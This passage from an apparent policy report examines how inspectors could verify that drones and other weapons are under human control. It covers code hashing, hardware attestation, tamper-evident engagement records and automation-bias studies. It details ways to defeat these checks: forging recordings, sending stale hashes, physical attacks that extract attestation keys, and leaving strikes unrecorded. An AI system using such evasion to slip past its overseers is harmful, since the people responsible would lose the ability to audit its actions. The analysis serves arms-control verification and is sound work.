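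A designer could put the fuse in the verification zone instead, so that the warhead arms only on a coded order from the operator. The silent Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia had no antenna to receive such an order, so an inspector could have failed them just by looking. But an operator could arm a drone while the link still worked, and the software could then choose its own target. The order could expire after a set time, which is easy to check. However, a drone that locks on at 1 kilometre and flies at 90 kilometres an hour would need the order to last 40 seconds, long enough to reach any other object within a kilometre. To be sure that the drone attacks only the object the operator marked, inspectors would still have to examine the tracking software.

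### Checks on chips, code and emissions

Owners who refuse to show any code could let inspectors look for AI chips, which are processors designed to run neural networks quickly. Mittelsteadt recommends this as a first step in deciding which weapons to inspect more closely. It works best on large drones that must process a lot of data at once. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that ordinary processors may be enough for a small drone, so one without an AI chip may still be able to select its own targets.

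Finding such a chip is also less informative now, because drones use these chips to navigate and to follow marked targets. In the invented sector described at the start, 35 of every 100 drones carried a computer that could recognise objects, but only 10 of those 35 used it to pick their own targets. An inspector who failed every drone with such a computer would wrongly reject 25.

After inspectors approve the code in a verification zone, they store its hash and compute it again on the next visit to check whether the code has changed. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting weapons with a device that broadcasts the hash from time to time, so that inspectors needn't return.

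The main problem is deciding what to hash. A crew loads a new mission file for every flight, so a hash that includes the file never matches. If the hash leaves the file out, the owner can put the switch for autonomous attack in it. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so each would need a new inspection. A computer with altered software could also send the old hash while running the new code.

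Mittelsteadt's other method for detecting later changes relies on the faint electromagnetic waves that unshielded electronics give off as they run. A sensor on the weapon would record the normal pattern during an inspection and raise an alarm if a new one appeared. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. The owner would not have to reveal any code, but would have to accept the sensor and leave the electronics unshielded.

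Ageing chips, power lines and jammers all disturb the pattern, and jammers are common on a front line. Even a low rate of false alarms would matter in a large fleet. If a sensor wrongly flagged 1 percent of unaltered drones, a fleet of 10,000 with 10 altered ones would produce about 100 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. The method is also poorly suited to detecting this violation. A drone with terminal guidance already runs its recognition network in lawful use, so letting the program pick from the list of objects instead of the operator would add only a few instructions to the millions it already runs.

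### Remote attestation

A computer that lies about its hash is a familiar problem for companies that rent computing power over the internet, and they already sell a partial solution. Remote attestation uses hardware to prove to somebody far away which software a machine is running. It works in five steps:

1. The chip contains a secret from the factory, from which it derives a signing key. The chip's maker issues a certificate for that key.
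2. When the protected software starts, the chip hashes its code and configuration.
3. The inspector sends a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the maker's certificate, the number against the one just sent, and the hash against a list of approved software.

The random number stops the owner from resending an old report. The result still depends on the chip's design, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the chip's maker, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

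In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a machine can defeat this protection. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker plugs a device between the computer's memory modules and their slots. The processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result, and the attacker exploits this repetition to extract secrets. On some processors these include the signing key, which the attacker can use to forge reports.

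Only new hardware would remove the flaw, and Sakurai thinks waiting for it is unrealistic as of 2026. The paper's remedy is to prove that the machine belongs to an organisation that guards it well, such as a large cloud company. That doesn't help an arms inspector, because the organisation guarding a drone is the army the inspector suspects.

Studies of how governments could verify agreements on large AI models also find that attestation is not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, but thought physical inspections could often replace the missing technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expected that states could probably get round checks built into chips until research had made substantial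 progress. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and placed attestation that could resist a state with physical access in the research category, but saw the gap between this and commercial attestation narrowing.

These studies mostly concern data centres. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and note that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. A drone that recognises fuel tanks uses such a system. Ansari warns that security demonstrated in data centres may not carry over to small devices in the field, where researchers keep finding flaws in the protected parts of processors.

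Engineers have also proposed attestation for drones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a protocol for checking a whole swarm, and the research project *CROSSCON* (2024) planned to check agricultural drones. For large fleets, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) still lists lightweight attestation as future research. These schemes mainly protect drones from outside tampering, whereas an arms inspector has to worry about tampering by the owner. Attestation also covers only the chip that signs the report, so an owner could declare one computer with approved software and use a hidden one to steer the drone.

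### Cheap drones by the million

Inspectors could check even a very large stock of cheap drones by sampling it. If 1 percent of the drones carried forbidden software, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that did. If 0.1 percent carried it, the inspectors would need to sample about 3,000. But sampling works only if the software is on the drones when the inspectors arrive. Crews can load it from a laptop, so an army could keep it out of every depot and send the files to the front.

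Manufacturers could make this harder with secure boot, which prevents a chip from running software without an approved signature. But many cheap drones use open-source autopilots that anyone can modify, and soldiers in field workshops swap radios, cameras and whole circuit boards to cope with jamming. A workshop that can replace a board doesn't need to defeat its secure boot. A single repair could also add a wire between two zones that inspectors had found separate. NSCAI likewise expected makeshift weapons built from commercial parts to be especially hard to control.

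Mittelsteadt's zones would suit large drones that carry missiles under their wings and return to base. Their release mechanism is separate from the steering, a few factories build them in modest numbers, and an inspector can find the same aircraft again a year later. Gubrud and Altmann add that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be hard for a government to hide. The reported test near Bakhmut, by contrast, needed ten quadcopters and a flight of about ten minutes.

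### Which claims an inspection could support

Inspectors could establish that a weapon can select its own targets by finding the mode in its menu or seeing it choose a target on a test rig. They could establish that a weapon cannot do so only if its construction rules it out, for instance because the release mechanism is not connected to any onboard computer. Even then, the finding would hold only for the day of the visit.

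For other weapons, a clean inspection is weak evidence. Suppose 90 of every 100 armies secretly keeping an autonomous mode would remove it before the inspectors came, and inspectors never reported a mode that wasn't there. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so it would lower even odds of cheating only to 0.9 to 1. The inspectors would still catch the other ten armies. Mittelsteadt counts this as a benefit, because an army that can't be sure of escaping detection may decide not to cheat.

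An inspector at the depot can also read which mode a drone is in, but the crew chooses the mode later, before launch. Only attestation at the launch site could show that choice, and it would need hardware whose reports the drone's owner can't falsify.

No advance inspection can show what happened in an attack. A drone that passed may have been given new software since, and a pilot may have steered one that failed. If inspectors had visited the factory that made the Molniyas, they might have seen the missing antenna and found the recognition code before anyone died in Zaporizhzhia. But they could not have learned whether the software had recognised a propane tank before the drone hit the wall.

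## Tamper-evident records of each attack

A person or a program chooses a target within a few seconds, and a recording of those seconds would be the most direct evidence of which one made the choice. Warships have carried recorders for decades, and in 1988 one ship's tapes disproved the crew's account of an attack.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, and about 290 people died. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said the plane had been diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its usual air corridor. The ship had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter at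 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots.

Two days after a U.S. warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a courier took the ship's data tapes to a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the tapes recorded the radar's measurements second by second and many of the buttons that console operators had pressed. The airliner had climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. It had stayed inside its corridor at about 380 knots, and the only identification code that the ship's main system logged from it was the one the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned. Several of the ship's crew nevertheless remembered a plane at 6,000 to 8,000 feet when the ship fired.

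The investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that men expecting an attack had interpreted what they saw to match that expectation. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more mechanical cause. The captain asked about track 4474, the airliner's original number on the ship's screens. By then the computer had renumbered the airliner 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy jet, so the answer, "descending, speed 450 knots", described the jet. This fits the tapes, which recorded one operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the missiles hit, when the jet was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots.

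The most important gap in the tapes was the display system that the captain and two senior officers used. Nobody could extract its data, so we don't know what those three had called up before the captain turned the firing key. Iran also had to take the laboratory's word that nobody had altered the tapes. Their contents embarrassed the navy that held them, which is a good reason to believe them, but tapes showing a diving fighter would have convinced few people in Tehran.

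### The Gubrud–Altmann scheme

Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 to make such recordings believable to an enemy, and Altmann restated the idea in 2024. A treaty would oblige governments to have a person control every attack and to keep proof of it, which an international body like the OPCW would check afterwards. The scheme covers weapons that people operate from a distance, and works like this:

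1. The government registers every such weapon with the treaty body. Engineers fit a "glass box" to each control console and each weapon. It is a small recorder whose hardware and software are open for anyone to examine.
2. The operator and the responsible commander unlock the weapon with physical keys that contain their identity codes.
3. During the attack the console stores the engagement record: the video and other data on the operator's screen, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. This "black box" stays with the government.
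4. When the operator orders the attack, the console's glass box notes the time. It also computes a hash of the recording, from just before the choice of target until shortly after the order. The hash and the time stamp together form a "use of force identifier".
5. The console sends the identifier over the ordinary control link to the weapon, whose own glass box stores it.
6. The weapon's glass box separately detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun, notes the time, and hashes the weapon's data about the event. The government takes custody of those data when the weapon returns.
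7. Inspectors visit periodically, check the glass boxes and copy the codes. A government could also gather the codes on a national server for the treaty body to download.
8. Months later, when the recording no longer matters to the fighting, the treaty body picks an attack and asks for it. It hashes the file it receives and compares the result with the code it already holds.

After the seventh step, the government can't change a recording unnoticed, and the treaty body still can't read any of it. A common type of hash is 256 bits long, so the chance that an altered file would have the same hash by chance is about 1 in 10^77.

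Two further comparisons connect the recording to the weapon. The console's time stamp must be earlier than the weapon's, because the order has to come before the shot. The weapon's glass box must also hold the console's identifier, which shows that the two were in contact at about the time of the attack. If software attacked alone, the box would record a shot without an identifier.

### One attack that passes and one that fails

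In a hypothetical case, a missile-carrying drone makes two attacks on the same afternoon in March. Inspectors copy the codes in April, and in October the treaty body asks for both recordings.

| Event | First attack | Second attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator marks a lorry | 14:32:05.2 | 14:47:31.1 |
| Operator orders the attack (console's glass box) | 14:32:09.4 | 14:47:31.8 |
| Missile leaves the drone (weapon's glass box) | 14:32:10.1 | 14:47:30.9 |
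| Identifier reaches the drone | 14:32:12.0 | 14:47:34.2 |
| First characters of the hash copied in April | 7c1e | b209 |
| First characters of the hash computed in October | 7c1e | b209 |

The first attack passes because the file is unchanged, the missile left 0.7 seconds after the order, and the drone received the identifier. An examiner can now watch the recording and see which lorry the operator marked.

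In the second attack the hashes also match, so nobody has edited the file, and the video shows an operator marking a lorry and ordering an attack. But the missile launched 0.9 seconds before the order, and before the operator marked the lorry. Most likely, the software fired and the operator's console updated afterwards.

The government could blame a clock error. The treaty body would then check other attacks made with the same console and drone. If the missile left between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds after the order in all forty of them, the two clocks normally agree to within about a tenth of a second. The government would then need to explain how the clocks could have been off by at least 1.5 seconds in this attack alone.

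A recording can also fail in a simpler way, through editing. If someone had edited a single frame of the first video over the summer, the October hash would not have begun with 7c1e, and the government would have had to say what it had changed.

### Weapons that don't come back

Most of the drones in this report destroy themselves and their glass boxes. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station store the data and compute both hashes. He adds that the detailed rules still need to be worked out.

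The modified version removes much of the protection because both codes come from one control station. In the original version, an army had to make two devices agree to fake a record, and one of them was on an aircraft that inspectors could examine. The recording may also stop early. If a pilot marks a truck from a kilometre away and the radio link fails behind a row of houses, the record ends with the mark, and only a witness or the wreckage can show whether the drone hit that truck or another.

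The defending army could partly restore the second check. Some drones fail to explode, and the army could read the identifier in each one's glass box and pass it to the treaty body. The attacker can't choose which drones will fail, so if one in ten failed, an army that made dozens of attacks without proper records would almost certainly leave an intact drone behind. Leaving the glass box off wouldn't help the attacker, because a drone without one would be evidence of a violation.

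Drones with no link need another version. The Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia on 6 July could not receive an identifier or send data back. If a treaty allowed such drones to fly to stored coordinates, the crew would have to deposit a hash of the mission file before launch. An inquiry could then have asked Russia for the file and seen how far from the petrol station the software was allowed to search for a tank. Any record of what the software recognised on the way would still have stayed on board.

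### False recordings

A hash protects a recording only once someone outside the army holds the hash. Before then, an army could let software carry out a strike, replay the video on a console, and film a soldier pressing the button. The hash of that film would match in any later check. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes the same gap in logs of how AI systems are trained.

A forger has from the attack until the deposit of the code to forge the record. If inspectors come every three months, an army may have three months in which only the tamper resistance of its own glass boxes protects the record. If the console sends each code out at once, the army has a few seconds or minutes.

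The treaty body could also make it harder to forge a recording in advance. It could publish a new random number every minute, and the console could display the current one on screen, where both videos would capture it. A recording that shows the number must have been made after the number was published and before the code was deposited. To fake one, the army would have to stage its film within that interval, with the right lorry on the right road.

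A forger might still generate such a film in time, so examiners would also check the recording against evidence that the army doesn't control. Kallenborn's signs of machine control are useful for this. If a bystander's video shows a drone turning towards a new vehicle within a tenth of a second, and the engagement record shows an operator spending four seconds on the same choice, either the video or the record is wrong.

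With these checks in place, the easiest way left to fake a human decision would be to have a person at a real console approve whatever the software proposes. The recording would be genuine, but that would not establish whether the approval reflected any judgement.

### Attacks that nobody records

An army can also avoid making a record. Linking the records, as in the warhead passport, solves part of this problem, and *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) sets out the same design for the logs of AI agents. If each use-of-force identifier contained the one before it, an army couldn't remove an attack from the middle of the series unnoticed. But it could still choose not to record the attack in the first place, and the chain would look complete.

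The same paper cites the public logs that protect websites as infrastructure that already works. Companies that issue security certificates for websites enter them in these logs, which are nearly complete because the main browsers reject unlogged certificates. A weapon could similarly arm only after receiving proof that the record existed. But only the army that owns a drone could enforce this check, and it may not have the strong incentive that browser makers have.

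So the treaty body would have to start from reported strikes. If someone reported that a drone hit a petrol station at 9:14, the body would ask the accused government for the matching record. Several records could match, because an identifier contains a time but no place, and an army that made 4,000 attacks a day would average nearly three a minute. Gubrud wrote in 2014 that the codes could tie records to places as well as times. Perry and Zhukov's method for warheads would let a government reveal the location without revealing the rest of the record.

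If no record matches a strike, someone else may have carried it out, the army may have lost the record of a lawful attack, or the army may have hidden the record. A registered number on the wreckage would rule out the first explanation.

Matching also helps estimate how complete the records are. If independent observers documented 200 strikes at random and the government produced a valid record for every one, the treaty body could be 95 percent confident that records were missing for fewer than about 1.5 percent of the government's strikes. But the sample wouldn't be random, because observers see strikes on towns, where people have phones. An army trying to hide strikes would use its unrecorded drones over empty tree lines at the front.

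People inside the army would know about unrecorded attacks, however. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that oblige soldiers to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. One crew may well keep quiet about one attack, but hundreds of unrecorded attacks would involve suppliers, programmers and several crews, any of whom might report them.

### Weapons that nobody registered

If a treaty requires registration, an unregistered attack drone is a violation whichever mode it was in. Altmann would add to the register measures from European arms control, under which governments exchange photographs and measurements of each type of weapon and let one another watch exercises and inspect bases.

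The method suits large aircraft better than small drones, which soldiers build and rebuild in workshops near the front. A drone without a number could belong to either army or to neither. An army that captures a drone also has an interest in the result, and could remove the number and present the drone as unregistered.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI agents of all kinds, including autonomous drones, as legal objects that belong to an identified legal person. Armed forces would also name an Accountable Officer for each system and write a mission plan that a computer can check each action against. The system's credentials would be checked against the registry, and its owner could revoke them if the enemy captured it. The officer's name would be the most valuable part for investigators, who could question that person about the area and the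 type of target. The proposal doesn't solve the problem of the missing number, and it leaves open how to deal with operators outside the framework, what the threat model is and how the system would perform in practice.

### Wrong clocks and jammed links

The time-order test works only if two clocks agree to within a fraction of a second. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts in a million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. If engineers set the glass boxes' clocks only at quarterly inspections, the two clocks could be minutes apart, and a gap of 0.7 seconds would not show which event came first. Many drones take the time from satellite signals, which armies in Ukraine jam and fake every day. *Cyber threat in drone systems* (Mohammed, Omolara and colleagues, 2025) lists fake satellite signals and falsified time stamps among the ways to defeat an investigation of a drone.

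The crew could set the weapon's clock to match the console's before every flight. With a better clock that drifts by one part in a million, the two would differ by only about 0.04 seconds after ten hours.

With a small change to the scheme, the examiner would not need to compare clocks. The console could send a fresh random code with the order, and the weapon's glass box would log the code's arrival and the missile's launch on its own clock. The examiner would then only need to check which came first. In the original version, the identifier reaches the weapon after the order, and possibly after the shot, so its arrival shows that a link existed but not that the weapon waited for a person's order.

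Sending the order and the code in one message also helps against jamming, because a jammer can't block one without blocking the other. If the identifier follows the order separately, a jammer can let the order through and block the identifier, which makes a lawful attack look unlawful.

Some records would still go missing, because equipment fails in war. If 5 percent of lawful attacks lost their identifier and every unlawful attack lacked one, a missing identifier would be 20 times as likely after an unlawful attack as after a lawful one. But in an army where one attack in a hundred broke the rule, an attack without an identifier would still have only about a one in six chance of being unlawful. The treaty body would need a second piece of evidence before accusing anyone, and an army that wanted to cheat would do it where jamming was heaviest.

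### Checking records at random

Altmann proposes that the treaty body choose attacks to check either because someone has raised a doubt or at random. Someone might raise a doubt if a drone reacted faster than a person could, or if a swarm split into more groups than the army could plausibly have had operators for. Random selection doesn't depend on anyone noticing something suspicious.

If a share f of the recorded attacks broke the rule and the treaty body checks n of them at random, the probability that it finds at least one violation is:

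1 − (1 − f)^n

If a share f of attacks broke the rule, the chance that a random check finds no violation is 1 − f, and the chance that n checks find none is (1 − f)^n. If 2 percent of attacks broke the rule and the body checked 100, it would find at least one violation with a probability of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87. With 150 checks, the probability rises to about 0.95. These probabilities hardly depend on whether the army made ten thousand attacks or a million, so a few examiners could cover a big war. At two hours a recording, one person could check 100 attacks in five weeks.

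The treaty body must hold the codes before it randomly selects which recordings to check, or the government could prepare the selected recordings. The formula also assumes that an examiner recognises every violation they see. If good staging hid half of the violations, the detectable rate would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, and 100 checks would have a 0.63 probability of finding at least one.

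Violations that never entered the records do much more damage. If an army made 10,000 attacks, 200 of them unlawful, and recorded only the 9,800 lawful ones, the treaty body would find no violations in the records even if it checked every file. If the army left out 180 of the 200 and recorded the other 20 by mistake, 0.2 percent of the records would be violations, and 100 checks would have only a 0.18 probability of finding at least one.

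The treaty body should therefore pick attacks to check at random from two lists, one of recorded attacks and one of strikes that others have observed. Checks on the first list test whether records have been falsified, and checks on the second test whether any are missing. Inspectors could also keep a list of the missiles that large drones carry, as the IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material, and ask about any that are missing without a recorded launch.

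### What exists so far

The records are cheap to store. A hash, a time stamp and a weapon's number take up less than 100 bytes, so the codes for a million attacks would fit on any memory stick. One minute of video of the operator's screen and one of the operator's hands take up about 75 megabytes at ordinary quality. For a million attacks, that is 75 terabytes, which would fit on a few large disk drives. Altmann calls the cost negligible compared with that of the weapons, and notes that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks.

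The complete system does not appear to exist anywhere. In 2024 Altmann wrote that the glass boxes and the connection to a treaty body still needed development, and that someone should study cheating systematically. He suggested simulations first and then trials with governments, modeled on the British and Norwegian work on warheads.

Ordinary drones are a poor starting point for tamper-evident records. Mohammed and colleagues surveyed 100 people with an interest in drones, who rated current models poorly on tamper-proof logging. Their review attributes this weakness partly to small memories, limited power and the difficulty of recording during flight. They recommend storage that can be written only once, backup copies of the log and sending data off the drone as it flies. These measures are meant to protect evidence from an outsider who hacks the drone, and they checked their framework against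 the literature and the survey but did not build it. Write-once storage would also be harder for an owner to wipe, but the owner could replace the chip.

Military rules come closest to requiring records during weapons reviews, which take place before an army fields a weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* explains that American reviewers ask whether a system can be shown to behave predictably, and that software companies are building auditable data pipelines from simulation to flight. Those pipelines are for engineers and reviewers. An investigator could use them to learn how the software behaved in tests, but would also need to know who ordered what in a particular attack and have some proof that nobody had changed the record since.

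*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a business software design for running many AI agents together, treats human decisions as evidence. It records who approved an action, on what authority, what information they saw, what they decided, when, and what they changed. Gubrud and Altmann's record has most of these, but not the authority or the changes. The AOS design also separates ordinary logs from audit records, which have rules about who may read them and how long they must be kept. A weapons treaty would need a rule on how long to keep records. Altmann expects requests within about a year, but courts often try war crimes many years later, and a code is useless once the government has deleted the file it refers to.

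### Who would hold the codes

Gubrud and Altmann would give the codes to the treaty body, but there is no treaty. Altmann counted more than 100 states in favour of a binding instrument in 2024 and 10 against, but the UN talks work by consensus. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the 128 parties to the convention that hosts the talks again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

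Altmann suggests that, until there is a treaty, a trusted intermediary could keep the hash codes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is genuine. Both sides would need to expect the intermediary to survive the war and resist pressure, and two intermediaries in different countries would be safer than one. A government could also publish its hash codes, since nobody can reconstruct the video from them, and then nobody would have to trust an intermediary.

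Gubrud and Altmann argue that a stolen database would contain only useless "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps could reveal useful information. An enemy who saw forty hashes stamped between three and four in the morning would know that an operation had taken place and roughly how big it was, and a month of time stamps would show the whole army's pattern of operations. The government could avoid this by combining each day's hashes into one and depositing only that, as Perry and Zhukov do with the fields of a warhead's record. It would then have to declare the number of attacks later, when auditors chose which ones to inspect at random.

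### Why a state might agree

The records would benefit a government mainly by letting it refute false accusations. An ordinary denial convinces almost no one, as Demir found when he denied the UN panel's account of Libya. If the crews there had deposited codes in March 2020, their government could have opened the recordings of the attacks on the convoys and shown a pilot choosing each truck. It might still have kept them closed, because a recording of a Kargu-2 over Libya would have proved a breach of the arms embargo.

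An engagement record could help a prosecutor, because it identifies the operator and the commander and contains everything the operator saw, including what the operator should have noticed but didn't. The Vincennes tapes contradicted the Navy's first account within weeks, and a government that remembers such a case may prefer to let only its own lawyers see its recordings. Altmann concedes that it is unknown whether states will ever release the originals.

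A government that wants to use autonomous weapons has no reason to join the scheme. A record of Ukraine's reported test near Bakhmut or of Russia's silent Molniyas would not have helped the side that launched them. The scheme serves governments that intend to keep a person in control and want others to believe it. It also puts some pressure on other governments, because their refusal stands out once their neighbours have joined.

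Altmann's delay would also make refusals more informative. An innocent army may refuse to open a recording during a war because it would reveal where its drones fly and how its crews work. If, using invented numbers, 90 of 100 guilty governments and 30 of 100 innocent ones would refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of guilt. A year later, when tactics have changed and the front has moved, perhaps only 5 of the innocent ones would still refuse. If the guilty ones refuse as often as before, the ratio rises to 18. This advantage depends on the codes, because without them a government could say that no recording had ever existed.

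## Whether a person really decided, and what the rules require

Suppose a government opens an engagement record, the hashes match, and the video shows an operator pressing the attack button four seconds after a lorry came into view. The weapon did not fire on its own, but the record would look the same whether the operator studied the picture or presses the button whenever the software proposes something. If both kinds of operator always leave a button press in the record, the press has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help an auditor distinguish between them.

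### Patriot missiles, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry the following year. The computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because its criteria for that class were very broad. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the jet's transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not directly see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide and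 fired in self-defence. The board noted that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if this crew had waited.

A person made that decision, with a minute to think about it, but the crew had no information that could have contradicted the computer.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). The radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the crew received an order to bring the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The console log of such an attack would contain a human command just before the launch, so an auditor who looked only for a human command would pass it,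 even though the command was to prepare the launchers and nobody had ordered them to fire.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It counted nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft. If the computer had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Even with that low error rate, a crew that trusted the system would have been wrong far too often, because nearly a third of its alarms would have been friendly aircraft.

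### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender does not fire weapons. People approved the names, and pilots dropped the bombs, so a record of each strike would show human decisions at every step.

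One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day, and described himself as a stamp of approval. The officers said their main check was that the person was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent correct, and then allowed wide use of the list. If 10 names in every 100 were wrong and nearly all of the 100 were men, checking that the person was a man would have removed almost none of the errors.

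The army denied the account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously but described their own conduct unflatteringly, which makes their account more credible than an enemy's accusation would be.

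The army's files could largely settle the dispute. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 3,080 hours at five minutes each. Logs of how long officers kept each file open, and how many names they rejected, would show which review time is closer to the truth.

### Deferring to a machine that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested this kind of deference directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone. Images flashed past, each with a symbol that marked it as an enemy or a civilian. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw. To make people take the task seriously,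 the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of a drone strike.

The robot's answers were random, and the researchers had warned participants that its advice could be wrong. Yet when it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgement in about 58 percent of cases in the first study and 67 percent in the second. The two studies had more than 500 participants in total. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on their first answers to about 50 percent, which is chance level, after they heard the robot's advice. A log of any one trial would show that a person looked at an image, heard advice, had a chance to reconsider, and chose.

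The participants were not soldiers, and remembering a symbol is different from recognising a lorry. Experience with AI also seems to matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced.

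Automated advice can also make operators more likely to miss what it doesn't flag. In a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran with 80 students in 1999, participants without a computer aid responded to 97 percent of a set of events, while those whose aid failed to flag the same events responded to 59 percent. A drone operator might similarly miss a school bus beside the target if the software had not outlined it.

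### Turning control into numbers

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. People have since given it several meanings, each of which suggests something an auditor could check.

In a primer for the think tank CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) wrote that the operator must make an informed, conscious decision, know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have a tested weapon and proper training. An auditor can time the decision and replay the operator's screen to see what the operator knew.

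The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2016) ranked weapon systems by who chooses the target. At the top, a person deliberates about a target before starting an attack. At the next level, the program lists targets and a person picks from them. Below that, the program picks and a person must approve, then the program picks and a person has a limited time to veto. At the bottom, no person is involved. Approval and veto systems look much alike on a console, but if the operator does nothing, an approval system holds fire and a veto system attacks. An auditor can tell them apart by running the weapon on a test rig and not pressing the button.

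The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood both the machine and their own responsibility. An auditor could check the first condition by running simulated flights on a test rig, as engineers could with the intact drones from Zaporizhzhia. To check the second, the auditor would ask the named officer what the weapon was likely to hit.

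ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) starts from the premise that someone who launches an autonomous weapon probably doesn't know what it will strike, or when and where. If the user can't know the target, control has to come from limits on where and for how long the weapon may search, and what it may search for.

| Measure | What the auditor reads | Warning sign |
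| --- | --- | --- |
| Time available | Seconds between the software's proposal and the order | The same few seconds for clear and unclear pictures |
| Information shown | Replay of the operator's screen | A label and a score, with nothing that could contradict them |
| Share of proposals refused | Refusals divided by proposals | Far fewer refusals than the software's known errors |
| Weapons per operator | How many weapons needed a decision at once | Too little time to look at each one |
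| Area and duration | The mission file | Many similar objects within reach, or a long wait after the last look |

If tests show that the software is wrong in 10 of 100 proposals and the operators refuse one, at least nine wrong proposals went through. If one operator supervises 20 drones that all reach their targets within five minutes, each drone gets an average of 15 seconds of the operator's attention, whatever the manual requires. The limit on area has the largest effect. A drone that may attack a propane tank within 5 kilometres of a point can search 10,000 times as much ground as one limited to 50 metres.

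The right numbers depend on the weapon. A naval gun like the Phalanx has only seconds to stop a missile, so a rule requiring its operator to spend five minutes on each target would make it useless. A treaty would have to allow fast decisions where almost everything in range is a missile and require slow ones over a city.

An army could meet all of these numbers on paper by locking the button for 30 seconds while the operator looks at a phone, ordering every crew to refuse 5 percent of proposals, or filling the screen with information that nobody reads. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh goes further and calls keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", according to UNITED24 Media. He thinks the speed and authority of the AI almost always pressure operators to defer. He says an operator who agrees with the AI and turns out to be right pleases everybody, while one who disagrees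 and turns out to be right changes nothing.

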